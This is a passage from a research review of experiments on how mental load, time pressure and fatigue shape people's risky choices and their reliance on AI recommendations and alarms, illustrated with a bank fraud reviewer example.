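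A regression weight also depends on how people perceive the numbers. *Suboptimal Decision Criteria Are Predicted by Subjectively Weighted Probabilities and Rewards* (Ackermann and Landy, 2014) varied both probability and reward in a visual detection task, without adding cognitive load. People moved their decision cutoffs too little, and these cutoffs were best predicted by assuming that people distort the probabilities and value the rewards subjectively. A reviewer who perceives 10% as 20% may therefore seem to give probability the wrong weight, when the error is in how they perceive the figure.

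Researchers could try to isolate that error by asking people how likely they think the AI is to be right. But confidence and decisions can respond differently to the same information. In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, people underused base rates in their decisions but relied on them more in their confidence ratings. Locke and Gaffin-Cahn found that some people let payoffs influence their confidence, which should depend only on how likely they are to be right, so a stated probability may reflect payoffs as well as belief.

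The order in which information appears also matters. *I Plan Therefore I Choose* discusses an experiment with moving dots in which potential payoffs affected choices less than probability did. People knew both from the start of each trial, so they could have prepared a response before they saw the dots. A fraud screen that shows the possible loss first and the AI's probability later could likewise lead reviewers to prepare a response before they see the probability, especially if they have little time. Experimenters can guard against this by showing both at once or alternating the order.

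### Measures of reliance on AI

Studies of AI advice usually measure whether or how far people follow the advice, rather than the separate weights they give to probability and payoff. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The main measure was whether they switched to the AI's option. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, used "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. Despite its name, this measure does not isolate the weight given to probability or payoff. It rose under time pressure, but either a default shift or giving less weight to signs that the AI was wrong could cause such a rise.

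The decision-theoretic framework by Guo and colleagues goes further. It defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. It then compares the person's average payoff with three reference points:

- the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following one's own judgment
- the best possible choice between the two in every case
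- the best that anyone could do while following the AI exactly as often as this person does.

The gap between the first two is the most that judgment about individual cases can add. The framework expresses its two kinds of loss as shares of that gap. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI at the wrong rate, and "discrimination loss" comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the fraud example, suppose a reviewer without the AI would release every payment, and that half the flags have a 0.30 probability of fraud and half have 0.10. The average expected loss is 16 if the reviewer follows every flag and 20 if they follow none, so the better fixed policy is to follow them all. Choosing correctly for each flag lowers the loss to 12, a gap of 4 from that policy. The noisy reviewer in the table has a reliance loss of 4% of this gap and a discrimination loss of 95%, which correctly suggests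 that the reviewer misjudges individual flags rather than following too many or too few overall.

The reviewer who ignores probability has a reliance loss of 92% and a discrimination loss of 12%. A reviewer with a very strong default shift (b = 4.4) has almost the same profile, with a reliance loss of 96% and a discrimination loss of 1%. The framework therefore detects noise well in this example, but researchers still need to vary the probability and the payoff to tell a default shift from a lost weight.

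Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments shows why the distinction matters. In a study with questions from a law school admission test, people followed the AI more often than they should have, and the original researchers blamed overreliance. But the excess accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answer. In another study, which asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was close to ideal. Cognitive load that pushed people towards the AI would have looked like an improvement in that study. An experiment on load therefore needs recommendations on both sides of the threshold.

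### Ways of imposing load

Memory tasks are the most common way of imposing load in economics experiments. A person memorises a number, makes a decision and then repeats the number. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, compared one-digit and eight-digit numbers, so only the load differed between conditions. In an n-back task, people follow a stream of letters or numbers and respond when the current one matches the one a set number of steps earlier. This occupies memory throughout the decision, but it may impose less load later in a long experiment as people get better at it. *N-back Temporal Stability*, a summary of a driving study, reports that accuracy rose and workload fell over 26 sessions.

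A concurrent task, such as monitoring a second screen or answering messages, is closer to an analyst's working day. It also lets people choose where to spend their effort. If the second task pays well, neglecting some fraud flags may be the right response, just as a busy reviewer may be right to skip phone calls.

Deadlines are easy to impose, but a very short one stops people from reading the information at all. Researchers can instead shrink the reward as time passes, which resembles a queue where each minute spent on one case delays the rest. *When time is money* reports that people generally adapted well to a shrinking reward. But they earned less when told to put accuracy first than when told to save effort, presumably because they lost more to delay than they gained from being more careful.

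Fatigue is harder to induce and remove. Researchers can keep people at a task for hours or study them after a night without sleep. Long sessions also bring practice and boredom, so comparing the first hour with the last can mislead unless another group does the same cases in the opposite order or takes breaks. Sleep loss affects alertness and mood as well as the ability to calculate. Researchers must compare sleep-deprived people with a rested group or with themselves after a normal night.

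### Checking that people felt the load

The simplest way to check cognitive load is to ask people about it. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). The study of AI abstention used a shorter scale, with three questions after all the decisions. A single rating at the end can't show which decisions people made under the most strain.

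Performance on the second task is a more direct check, but it can be ambiguous. In Deck and colleagues' comparison of loads, people recalled the eight-digit number correctly only 48% of the time. Some may have tried hard and failed, and others may have given up on the number to concentrate on the decision, which would have removed the load. The results were similar in only the trials with correct recall, so giving up probably did not distort them much.

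A third check uses a problem that ought to become harder under load. Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated the experiment by Deck and Jahedi with 198 people. Remembering eight digits instead of one reduced correct multiplications from 74% to 59%, but the earlier effect on risk-taking did not reappear. Ball and colleagues suggest that people under load choose how to divide their effort, and that different groups may divide it differently. People can put more effort into the decision and less into the arithmetic, or the reverse. A drop in arithmetic scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the load affected the decisions about risk.

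None of these checks measures noise in the decision itself. To measure it, researchers can repeat a case and see whether the person makes the same choice, or test whether all of a person's choices fit one stable set of preferences. Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) took the second approach in *Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load*. Memory load made people worse at a reasoning task, but their choices remained as consistent as before.

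### Four loads in the same people

Deck and colleagues' experiment is the best guide to how much the choice of method matters. It gave each of 120 people all four kinds of load. People had 21 seconds for each decision, except under the deadline. Recalling the number or the dots correctly was worth $35, about twice as much as solving a sum, so people had a good reason to remember them.

The average payoff of each standard 50-50 gamble was $0.50 to $2 more than the sure sum. In a control question, even the gamble's worse outcome was $2 more than the sure sum, so turning the gamble down was a mistake.

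| Condition | Sums right | Logic puzzles right | Standard gambles chosen | Plainly better gamble chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 81% | 60% | 57% | 93% |
| Eight-digit number | 69% | 53% | 44% | 91% |
| Dot pattern | 79% | 58% | 52% | 85% |
| Repeated letters | 67% | 51% | 47% | 87% |
| Deadline of 3–5 seconds | 24% | 35% | 45% | 81% |

The deadline impaired arithmetic and logic by far the most, but it reduced gambling by about as much as the number and the letters did. The size of a load's effect on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

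Random guessing can explain only part of the fall in gambling. People who guess choose the gamble half the time, so more guessing would lower the rate from 57% towards 50%, but not below it. Under three of the four loads, the rate fell below 50%. People under those loads may have given less weight to the higher prize, or they may have chosen the sure sum by default. The analysis compared only how often people gambled, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. But because the payoffs varied at random, researchers could in principle use the same data to estimate the weight people gave to payoff under each load, though only over a narrow range of payoffs.

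The loads also appeared to affect the same people, since those who gambled less under one load tended to gamble less under another (correlations between 0.43 and 0.52). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Deck and colleagues measured every change from the same four gambles without load. Someone who happened to gamble often on those four would appear to become more cautious under every load. If chance affected all the conditions equally, this shared baseline alone would produce correlations of about 0.5.

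Sorting people by their arithmetic and then comparing their gambles avoids this problem. The 92 people whose arithmetic suffered most from the number accepted gambles 8 to 13 percentage points less often under each load, while the other 28 showed no consistent change. This suggests that load affects the same people in both tasks, although 28 is a small group. The published version also reports that load had the greatest effect on people who scored well on a test of resisting their first answer. A busy day may therefore do the most harm to the judgment of reviewers who normally question their first answer.

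### What people look at

Two reviewers can make the same decision even if one never reads the cost of a missed fraud and the other reads it but disregards it. Eye tracking can distinguish them by recording where people look and for how long. Payne and colleagues used a cheaper method called Mouselab, which hides each figure behind a box until the person moves the cursor over it.

In one experiment, 16 students looked at sets of four gambles, sometimes without a time limit and sometimes for only 15 seconds. The probabilities and payoffs differed between sets, and students opened boxes to see them. With the deadline, they opened an average of 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities, 29% instead of 25%.

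Although probabilities took up a larger share of viewing time, the time spent on them fell from about 6.4 seconds to 2.3, because total viewing time fell from 25.7 seconds to 8.1. The larger share therefore doesn't show that people gave probability more weight. Choices became less accurate under the deadline in the first half of the session but recovered in the second, so a short experiment could have overstated the harm. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, a much larger Mouselab study with over 2,300 participants, used a computational method to find the strategies that make the best use of limited mental effort. These included the full calculation and a simple rule that relies on the most important piece of information.

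Viewing times also don't capture what people already know. An experienced fraud analyst may give heavy weight to the cost of blocking an honest customer without looking it up. Changing the costs from case to case forces the analyst to look. If the analyst then opens the cost box under load but makes the same decision whatever it contains, the analyst isn't using the payoff, and displaying the figure more prominently may not help.

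## Experiments with gambles under mental load, time pressure and fatigue

A reviewer who decides on a fraud flag is choosing between two gambles. If the flag has a 30% chance of being right, following it means a 70% chance of losing 20, and ignoring it means a 30% chance of losing 100. Psychologists and economists have long studied how load affects choices like this, using gambles for money and no AI. Most of their experiments give participants the exact probabilities and payoffs, so a poor choice can't be due to a lack of information. They mainly disagree about whether load changes how people weigh that information or only makes their choices less consistent.

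### The case for noise

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) tested these two explanations against each other in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*. Their three experiments used gambles, choices between earlier and later rewards, and strategic games, and people made their choices with and without an n-back memory task. The researchers fitted a model that estimated people's preferences separately from the consistency of their choices. In all three experiments, load mainly reduced consistency and had much less effect on preferences.

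Random choice is easy to mistake for a change in attitude to risk. Suppose load makes people choose at random on a third of occasions but leaves their attitude to risk unchanged. Someone who normally accepts a particular gamble 90% of the time would accept it 77% of the time and look more cautious, while someone who normally accepts it 10% of the time would accept it 23% of the time and look more daring.

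Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) found this confusion in research on cognitive ability, where some studies had linked lower ability to more risk-taking and others to less. Their meta-analysis of 30 studies and 62 effect sizes, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, found no credible link between ability and risk aversion, and traced the apparent links to the design of the tests. Suppose a test offers ten gambles, of which only three are worth taking on average. Someone who decides by tossing a coin takes about five and scores as a risk-seeker. If seven were worth taking, the same person would score as cautious. People who make more errors tend to score more like the coin-tosser, whatever their attitude to risk.

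The meta-analysis compared people of different ability, so it provides only indirect evidence about load. But a bank could make the same mistake with its analysts. In the two-weight model described earlier, extra noise made the reviewer follow fewer of the 0.30 flags and more of the 0.10 flags. A bank with mostly strong flags would conclude that busy analysts distrust the AI, while a bank with mostly weak flags would conclude that they rely on it too much.

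### Evidence that load does more than add noise

If load only made people choose at random more often, it should affect easy and hard choices alike. Dominiak and Duersch (2024), in *Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load*, gave 259 people simple choices that can test this. One group had no load, another held a two-digit number in memory during each choice, and a third held a six-digit number. People recalled the six-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time, so most carried the load.

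| Choice | No load | Two digits | Six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a 75% chance of €10 over a 50% chance (€5 otherwise) | 88% | 80% | 69% |
| Took €5.10 over €5 | 91% | 95% | 92% |
| Took two 50% draws that must both succeed over a single 25% draw, with the same prize | 61% | 71% | 55% |
| Took a sure €5 over a 50% chance of €10 | 79% | 64% | 67% |

The first choice is the clearest test of whether people use probability. Both options paid either €5 or €10, and the better one paid an extra 10 cents. No attitude to risk could justify taking the worse option. Yet the share of people who took it rose from 12% without load to 31% when they had to remember six digits.

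About half the six-digit group would have had to guess to produce that result. The same amount of guessing would have cut the share taking €5.10 over €5 from 91% to about 71%, but the actual share was 92%. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that general randomness can't explain all their results. They suggest that memory tasks compete with deliberate reasoning but don't affect intuitive choices.

A narrower version of the noise explanation could still be right. Load may cause random errors only when people have to work something out, which they don't when choosing between €5.10 and €5. Either way, load is likely to make fraud decisions worse, because the reviewer has to combine a probability with two costs.

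The two-draw choice tests whether people can combine probabilities. Both options had a 25% chance of winning, and the two-draw option paid 10 cents more. A reviewer faces a similar calculation when a loss depends on two events, such as a payment being fraudulent and the bank failing to recover the money. The results are less clear here, because the share choosing correctly rose with two digits and fell with six. Only the difference between those two groups came close to statistical significance (p = 0.056). But among people who did well on a later reasoning test, the six-digit group chose correctly significantly less often than either of the other groups.

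Dominiak and Duersch also found that load made people less likely to take the sure €5, whereas Deck and colleagues had found that it made people more cautious. Dominiak and Duersch's effect weakened or disappeared when they excluded people who had failed a memory task or turned down the extra 10 cents, so it may have come from people who weren't paying attention.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Dominiak and Duersch also gave conflicting results on risk-taking. In two of them, load made people significantly more cautious when one option was a sure sum, but not when both were gambles. A sure sum is easier to evaluate, which may be part of its appeal to a busy person. Following a fraud flag and ignoring it are both gambles, so this effect may not apply to that decision. It could apply to a phone call that settles the matter at a fixed cost of 5, though the call itself takes effort.

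### What people take in

Load could change a decision by keeping people from taking in the figures at all. Hinson, Whitney and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice* by asking people about the options they had just seen. The analysis covered 76 people, who chose between a small sure gain or loss and a gamble. The chance of winning was 33% or 67%, and the amounts were a hypothetical $20 or $80. One group held five letters in memory, two groups held a single emotional word, and a fourth had no load.

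The single words had no reliable effect on the quality of choices. People who remembered letters picked the option with the higher expected value about 10 percentage points less often than people without load. Hinson and colleagues also fitted curves relating each gamble's average value to the chance that people took it. The following figures come from the curves for the second half of the session.

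| Sure option | Average value of the gamble | Gamble taken, no load | Gamble taken, five letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of $5 | +$27 | 87% | 59% |
| Gain of $5 | −$27 | 11% | 14% |
| Loss of $5 | +$7 | 66% | 58% |
| Loss of $5 | −$13 | 32% | 41% |

When the sure option was a gain, load mostly made people turn down good gambles, which suggests that they favoured the sure sum as well as choosing more randomly. When the sure option was a loss, load moved the rate at which people chose the gambles towards 50% from above and below, as more random choice would. The second pattern may be the better guide to fraud review, where every mistake is a loss.

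Under the letter load, choices responded roughly half as strongly to average value, as measured by the slope of the curve, much as if both weights in the two-weight model had been halved. Hinson and colleagues varied both the odds and the amounts but did not estimate separately how choices responded to each, so load may have affected one response more than the other.

After each choice, people answered a true-or-false question about the options, such as whether the gamble had offered a 67% chance of winning $20. The letter group was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the group without load and made its choices about 0.9 seconds faster. Some people in the letter group may never have taken in the figures, while others may have used them to choose and then forgotten them before the question.

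Attention to a figure does seem to be related to the weight people give it. Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*, studied this without adding load. They used Mouselab to record how long 90 people looked at each figure before choosing between gambles. They then fitted the choices with prospect theory, in which people act on a distorted version of the stated probability. In a simplified form of their equation, a stated probability p has the effect of

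p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If γ is 1, there is no distortion. A lower γ makes different probabilities feel more alike. With a γ of 0.5, for example, a reviewer treats a probability of 0.10 as 0.25 and one of 0.30 as 0.40. Both distorted values are above the fraud reviewer's threshold of 1/6, so the reviewer would wrongly follow the weaker flag. In terms of odds, γ has the same effect as the weight on probability in the two-weight model.

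People who spent longer looking at the probabilities tended to have a higher γ, with a correlation of 0.26. The link remained after Pachur and colleagues allowed for the total time each person spent on a problem. In a second experiment, directing people's attention towards gains or losses changed how heavily they weighted losses. Attention can therefore affect the weight people give to payoffs, but the evidence for probabilities is only a weak correlation.

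This suggests a plausible way for load to reduce the weight people give to probability. In the experiment by Payne and colleagues, a 15-second deadline cut the time people spent looking at probabilities by almost two thirds. But participants in that experiment and in Pachur and colleagues' study had no second task, so neither study shows that memory load has the same effect.

### How often a loss occurs and how large it is

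People may also simplify a decision by attending to how often they lose and neglecting how much. Hawthorne and Pierce (2015), in *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 60 students draw cards from four decks and learn the payoffs as they went. Half the students also listened to a stream of numbers and clicked a counter whenever they heard one containing a 3.

Decks A and B paid $100 a card and decks C and D paid $50, but losses made A and B bad choices in the long run. Half the cards in deck A carried a loss. Only one card in ten did in deck B, but that loss was $1,250, so ten cards from deck B lost $250 overall. Students with the second task drew significantly more cards from deck B than students without it.

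A fraud reviewer could make a similar mistake. Suppose ten payments are flagged, and each flag has a 0.30 probability of being right. Ignoring the flags leads to about three losses of 100, or 300 in total. Following them leads to about seven losses of 20, or 140. A reviewer who considers only how often things go wrong would ignore the flags and lose more than twice as much.

Hawthorne and Pierce also report that the students with the second task were less sensitive to payoff size, but this result is doubtful. It was significant when they compared overall scores (p = 0.03) but not when they analysed the same draws in blocks of 20 (p = 0.33). The block scores add up to the overall score, so the two comparisons between groups should have agreed. The evidence is stronger for the preference for deck B and the greater response to loss frequency. Hawthorne and Pierce call this response "awareness"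 of frequency, but they inferred it from the students' draws and did not ask the students what they had noticed.

*Effects of working memory load on uncertain decision-making* reports results from a modified version of the same task under no, low or high load. Load had only a marginal effect on overall scores, although people under high load drew more often from both losing decks than people without load. All three groups reached the same level of explicit understanding of the task. Some people under load may therefore know which option is worse and still choose it, whereas Hinson and colleagues found that people lacked this knowledge.

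### Time pressure

There is more research on time pressure, but its results are no more consistent. Belli and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 effects from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in the other 61.5%.

Whether time pressure increased or reduced risk-taking depended partly on the task. It was more likely to reduce risk-taking when people read a description of the risk instead of learning it from experience, when the outcomes were losses, and when people made actual choices instead of reporting their attitudes. Absolute time limits led to more risk-taking than relative ones, and ambiguous limits led to less risk-taking than objective ones.

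Time pressure tends to reduce risk-taking in situations like that of a fraud reviewer who reads a stated probability and chooses between possible losses. Releasing a payment is the riskier action because it could lose 100, while blocking it could lose only 20. If the finding carries over, hurried reviewers would block more payments. They would follow more of the AI's flags but reject more of its all-clears, so they would not become more accepting of its recommendations in general.

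The comparison group can also change the result. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. People chose between a sure gain or loss and a 50-50 gamble. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering.

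With gains, the hurried group took the gamble 61% of the time and the delayed group 67%. With losses, the hurried group took it 53% of the time and the delayed group 46%. Depending on the experiment, 17–29% of the hurried group made inconsistent choices, compared with 3–15% of the delayed group. Kirchler and colleagues estimated this inconsistency separately from risk preference and still found that the groups' preferences differed, most reliably for losses.

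The last experiment also included a group with no time rule, which took 45% of the loss gambles, the same as the hurried group. The delayed group took 40%, so the forced wait, rather than the deadline, changed people's willingness to gamble on losses. The deadline did make choices noisier than having no time rule, although the difference was clear only for gains.

Every gamble had a 50% chance of winning, so these experiments can't measure how much weight people give to probability. But they show that a researcher who compares a rushed group only with a delayed group can't tell which group has changed. The effect of waiting is also useful to know, because a bank could impose a delay on its reviewers.

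*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two small experiments, and in one of them a much shorter deadline had a large effect. The researchers described the same sure outcome either as a gain ("keep 15 yuan" out of 60) or as a loss ("lose 45 yuan"). The gamble was identical in both cases, and its average value equaled the sure outcome. People tend to prefer the sure option when they read about a gain and the gamble when they read about a loss, which psychologists call a framing effect.

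In the first experiment, with 26 people, a one-second deadline lowered gambling from 36% to 11% when the sure outcome was a gain and raised it from 49% to 85% when the sure outcome was a loss. People looked at the gamble more often than at the sure option without the deadline, but looked at the sure option more often with it. The deadline also cut the total number of fixations by about half. People under the deadline may have had time to react to the words "keep" and "lose" but not to compare the options.

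The reported size of this effect may be unreliable. The paper reports that people without a deadline gambled on losses 49% of the time overall, but 69% and 57% of the time for the two positions on the screen, which can't average to 49%. Also, only the people without a deadline were told to think carefully and shown after every choice how many points they had earned. In the second experiment, with 24 people, the deadline did not significantly increase the framing effect.

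That experiment instead showed one option half a second before the other. Under the deadline, people facing a loss chose the gamble 71% of the time if it appeared first and 53% if it appeared second. On a fraud screen, figures that load at slightly different speeds could plausibly have a similar effect on a rushed reviewer.

### Probability matching and the easiest response

Load doesn't always make choices worse. Suppose a green light appears on 70% of trials and a red one on 30%, in random order, and a person earns the same amount for each correct guess. Always guessing green is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess green on about 70% of trials and red on the rest. This probability matching, described earlier, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

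Schulze and Newell (2016), in *Taking the easy way out?*, describe two explanations for probability matching, such as guessing green 70% of the time when green appears 70% of the time. People may be looking for a pattern in the sequence, and any real pattern would have to contain 70% green. Or they may be making a mistake, because they have too little mental capacity or feedback to find the better strategy of always guessing green. In 2004, Wolford and colleagues found that people matched less when they also had a memory task, which seemed to favour the pattern explanation. But in 2011, Otto and colleagues found no difference between people with and without a second task.

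Schulze and Newell suspected that the effect of load depends on which strategy is easier. Always guessing green usually means pressing the same key, while matching means keeping track of past guesses. They gave some students keys that swapped colours on 30% of trials, so that pressing one key throughout would produce matching. The table shows how many of the 25 students in each group chose the more likely colour at least 95% of the time over the last 100 trials.

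| | Keys stayed the same | Keys swapped on 30% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no load | 7 | 7 |
| First experiment, memory load | 10 | 2 |
| Second experiment, no load | 3 | 3 |
| Second experiment, memory load | 9 | 2 |

Without load, swapping the keys did not change how many students used the best strategy. With load, far fewer students used it when the swapped keys made it harder to carry out. In the first experiment, students with both load and swapped keys also learned the probabilities less accurately, which could have caused the difference. In the second experiment, everyone learned the probabilities before the memory task began, which reduced this problem, and the result was similar.

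Load by itself had no significant effect on how often students chose the more likely colour in either experiment. Earlier studies may have disagreed because a person under load who repeats the easiest action looks more rational if that action is the best one and less rational otherwise.

The same could happen with fraud flags. If blocking is the easier action, a reviewer under load may block every flagged payment. This is the best response, and much better than matching, when flags have a 0.30 probability of being right, but it is the wrong response when the probability is 0.10. A bank that tested its reviewers only on the stronger flags might conclude that load had improved their judgment.

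### Sleepiness and long sessions

Fatigue may not affect risky choices in the same way as a memory task does. Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2017), in *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, had people divide money between two risky assets, some at a time of day that suited their body clock and others at a time that did not. Those tested at the wrong time chose as consistently as the others but took more risk.

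This is almost the reverse of what Olschewski and colleagues found with memory load, which mainly made choices less consistent and left preferences largely unchanged. The two experiments used different tasks, so the kind of load may not fully explain the contrast. Being tested at an awkward hour is also much milder than working through the night. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tired reviewer will behave like one who is trying to remember something.

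There is less evidence on the effect of time spent on the task. In *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking* (Singh, Dutt and Rao, 2026), participants made 50 choices between a safe and a risky option. Among those who answered a trivia question before each choice, risk-taking did not change significantly over the session. But 50 choices may be too few to tire anyone, whereas a fraud analyst's shift lasts for hours.

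### What gambles leave out

Few of these experiments measured the effect of load on probability and payoff separately, even when they varied both.

| Experiment | Load | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominiak and Duersch, 75% or 50% chance of €10 | Memory | Differed between options | Same, apart from 10 cents |
| Hinson and colleagues | Memory | Varied | Varied |
| Hawthorne and Pierce | Listening task | Differed between decks, learned | Differed between decks, learned |
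| Kirchler and colleagues | Deadline or forced wait | Fixed at 50% | Sure amount varied |
| Gong and colleagues | Deadline | Varied | Varied, with equal average values |
| Schulze and Newell | Memory | Fixed at 70% and 30% | Same for both colours |

Hawthorne and Pierce came closest to separating probability from payoff, with one score for loss frequency and another for payoff. But the students they tested had to learn both from experience, so load may have affected what they learned as well as how they used it.

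Experiments with gambles also don't include a recommendation, so they can't show whether load makes people defer to an AI. The nearest equivalent is the easy response in Schulze and Newell's experiments, which appealed to participants because it was easy to enter on the keyboard. A reviewer may also accept a recommendation because the AI has been right before, or because agreeing with it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. These reasons could matter more under load, or they could lead a reviewer to follow the AI just as often without it.

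Participants in a gamble have only the stated probability to judge the odds by. A fraud reviewer can notice an unusual payee and adjust the stated probability, and load might disrupt that step even if the reviewer weighs the final figure correctly. Most gambles also involve the participant's own money, while the cost of a missed fraud usually falls on a customer or the bank.

In most gambling experiments, people have nothing to check, but in Singh and colleagues' experiment they could pay one point to see a gamble's exact probability before deciding whether to take it. On each trial, they chose between a safe payment of about three points and a gamble with roughly a 20% chance of about 17 points.

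The trivia questions reduced risk-taking from 51% to 43% of choices but had no overall effect on how often people paid for the information. Half the participants had received electrical brain stimulation before the task and the rest a sham version, and the questions' effect on paying differed significantly between the two groups. In the sham group, people with trivia questions paid on 22% of trials and people without them on 30%. In the stimulated group, the figures were 35% and 28%. The paper includes no test of whether the difference within either group was reliable by itself.

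The information was also worth less than the one point it cost. The true probability was always between 18% and 22%, so for someone who had learned this and wanted the most points, seeing the exact figure could improve a choice by at most 0.36 points on average. Paying less often under load would therefore have been an improvement. To test whether load makes people skip worthwhile checks, an experiment would need some checks that are worth more than they cost and some that are not.

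## Experiments with alarms under high workload

In alarm experiments, a machine sounds an alarm or stays silent, and a person decides whether to act. This is the simplest form of recommendation, which participants in the gambling experiments did not have. Psychologists used alarms to study how people respond to imperfect machines long before AI recommendations existed, and in some of these experiments participants had other work to do at the same time.

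### The cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond slowly to later ones or ignore them. This cry-wolf effect depends on the alarm's predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

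A single false alarm can make people slower to respond to a later true one. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in a driving simulator that warned them when an ambulance or police car was coming up behind. Drivers whose first alert was true held up the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those who had already had one false alert. The gap had mostly closed by the last alert, when both groups had experienced one true and one false alert.

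In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning they responded to alarms at about the rate the alarms were true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

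The alarms also differed in urgency, with green, yellow or red lights and matching cockpit sounds. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same shares of true alarms, reports that alarm urgency and main-task difficulty both had modest but significant effects on response rates. Urgency is a rough stand-in for payoff, because a more urgent alarm suggests worse consequences if it is ignored. But a red light and an insistent sound are also harder to overlook, so the students may not have been weighing consequences at all.

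In an experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000), as Weibull and colleagues describe it, people did a main task three times, at increasing difficulty, while alarms arrived at a low, medium or high rate. A harder main task and more frequent alarms both made people respond less well to the alarms. Manzey and colleagues summarise the result as a stronger cry-wolf effect under high workload. Fatigue may also have contributed if the hardest round always came last.

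People in that experiment still adjusted their response rate to the alarm's reliability, except for a few who responded to every alarm and one who responded to none. Weibull and colleagues report that people who use an all-or-none strategy say they do so because it leaves the most attention for the main task. This is a sensible reason if the alarms all look alike.

An alarm system can also be wrong when it gives no alarm. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* therefore distinguishes compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (taking no action when there is no alarm). For the fraud reviewer, compliance means blocking a flagged payment and reliance means releasing a cleared one. Both terms describe behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that neither implies the behaviour comes from trust. In Meyer's account, compliance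 depends mainly on the predictive value of the alarms, and reliance on the predictive value of the all-clears. A general shift towards accepting the machine's output would raise both compliance and reliance.

### A simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested both kinds of response in four experiments with 256 students, who ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers of product arrived each minute, and each stayed for five seconds. An alarm system showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. The student could let the container pass or click a button to have it reworked. A correct decision earned 2 points, and a missed fault or needless rework lost 2. Between containers, students calculated how much of various chemicals to order, earning 1.5 points per correct order. They received a basic payment and a bonus that depended on their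 points.

The alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the alarm's predictive value by changing the base rate of faults, and each student worked with one of the five versions.

| Share of containers that are faulty | Share of alarms that are right | Share of all-clears that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 18% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
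| 33% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 54% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 81% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each wrong decision, and then saw the system's true figures. They therefore knew the probabilities from both experience and description before they did two tasks at once.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the alarms they received. Both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty, so following every alarm was the best response when the predictive value was above one half. Of the 21 students with predictive values of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 followed nearly all the alarms. Of the 35 students with predictive values of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 followed some and ignored others, and three followed nearly all of them.

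At a predictive value of 0.3, the students who followed some of the alarms followed 47% of them on average, which would earn about 0.05 points per alarm. Ignoring every alarm would have earned 0.8 points per alarm. Ignoring the alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect, was therefore the best response to these payoffs, and it also left more time for the chemical orders. With the fraud reviewer's costs and a threshold of 1/6, ignoring the same alarms would have been a mistake.

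Students were slower to stop relying on the green lights. At the highest base rate, 59% of the green lights were wrong, so the best response was to rework every container. Only two of the ten students in that group came close to doing so.

*Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey) appears to analyse the same 56 students. After the practice round, students overestimated the lowest predictive value and underestimated the two highest, which would have made the alarm systems seem more alike than they were. These estimates correlated at 0.65 with how often students followed alarms, and trust did not explain the link. Students trusted the alarms least when half were right, even less than when 10% were right, so they may have been rating how predictable the system was. A bank that asks its reviewers how much they trust an AI may therefore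 learn little about how often they follow it.

### When people can check

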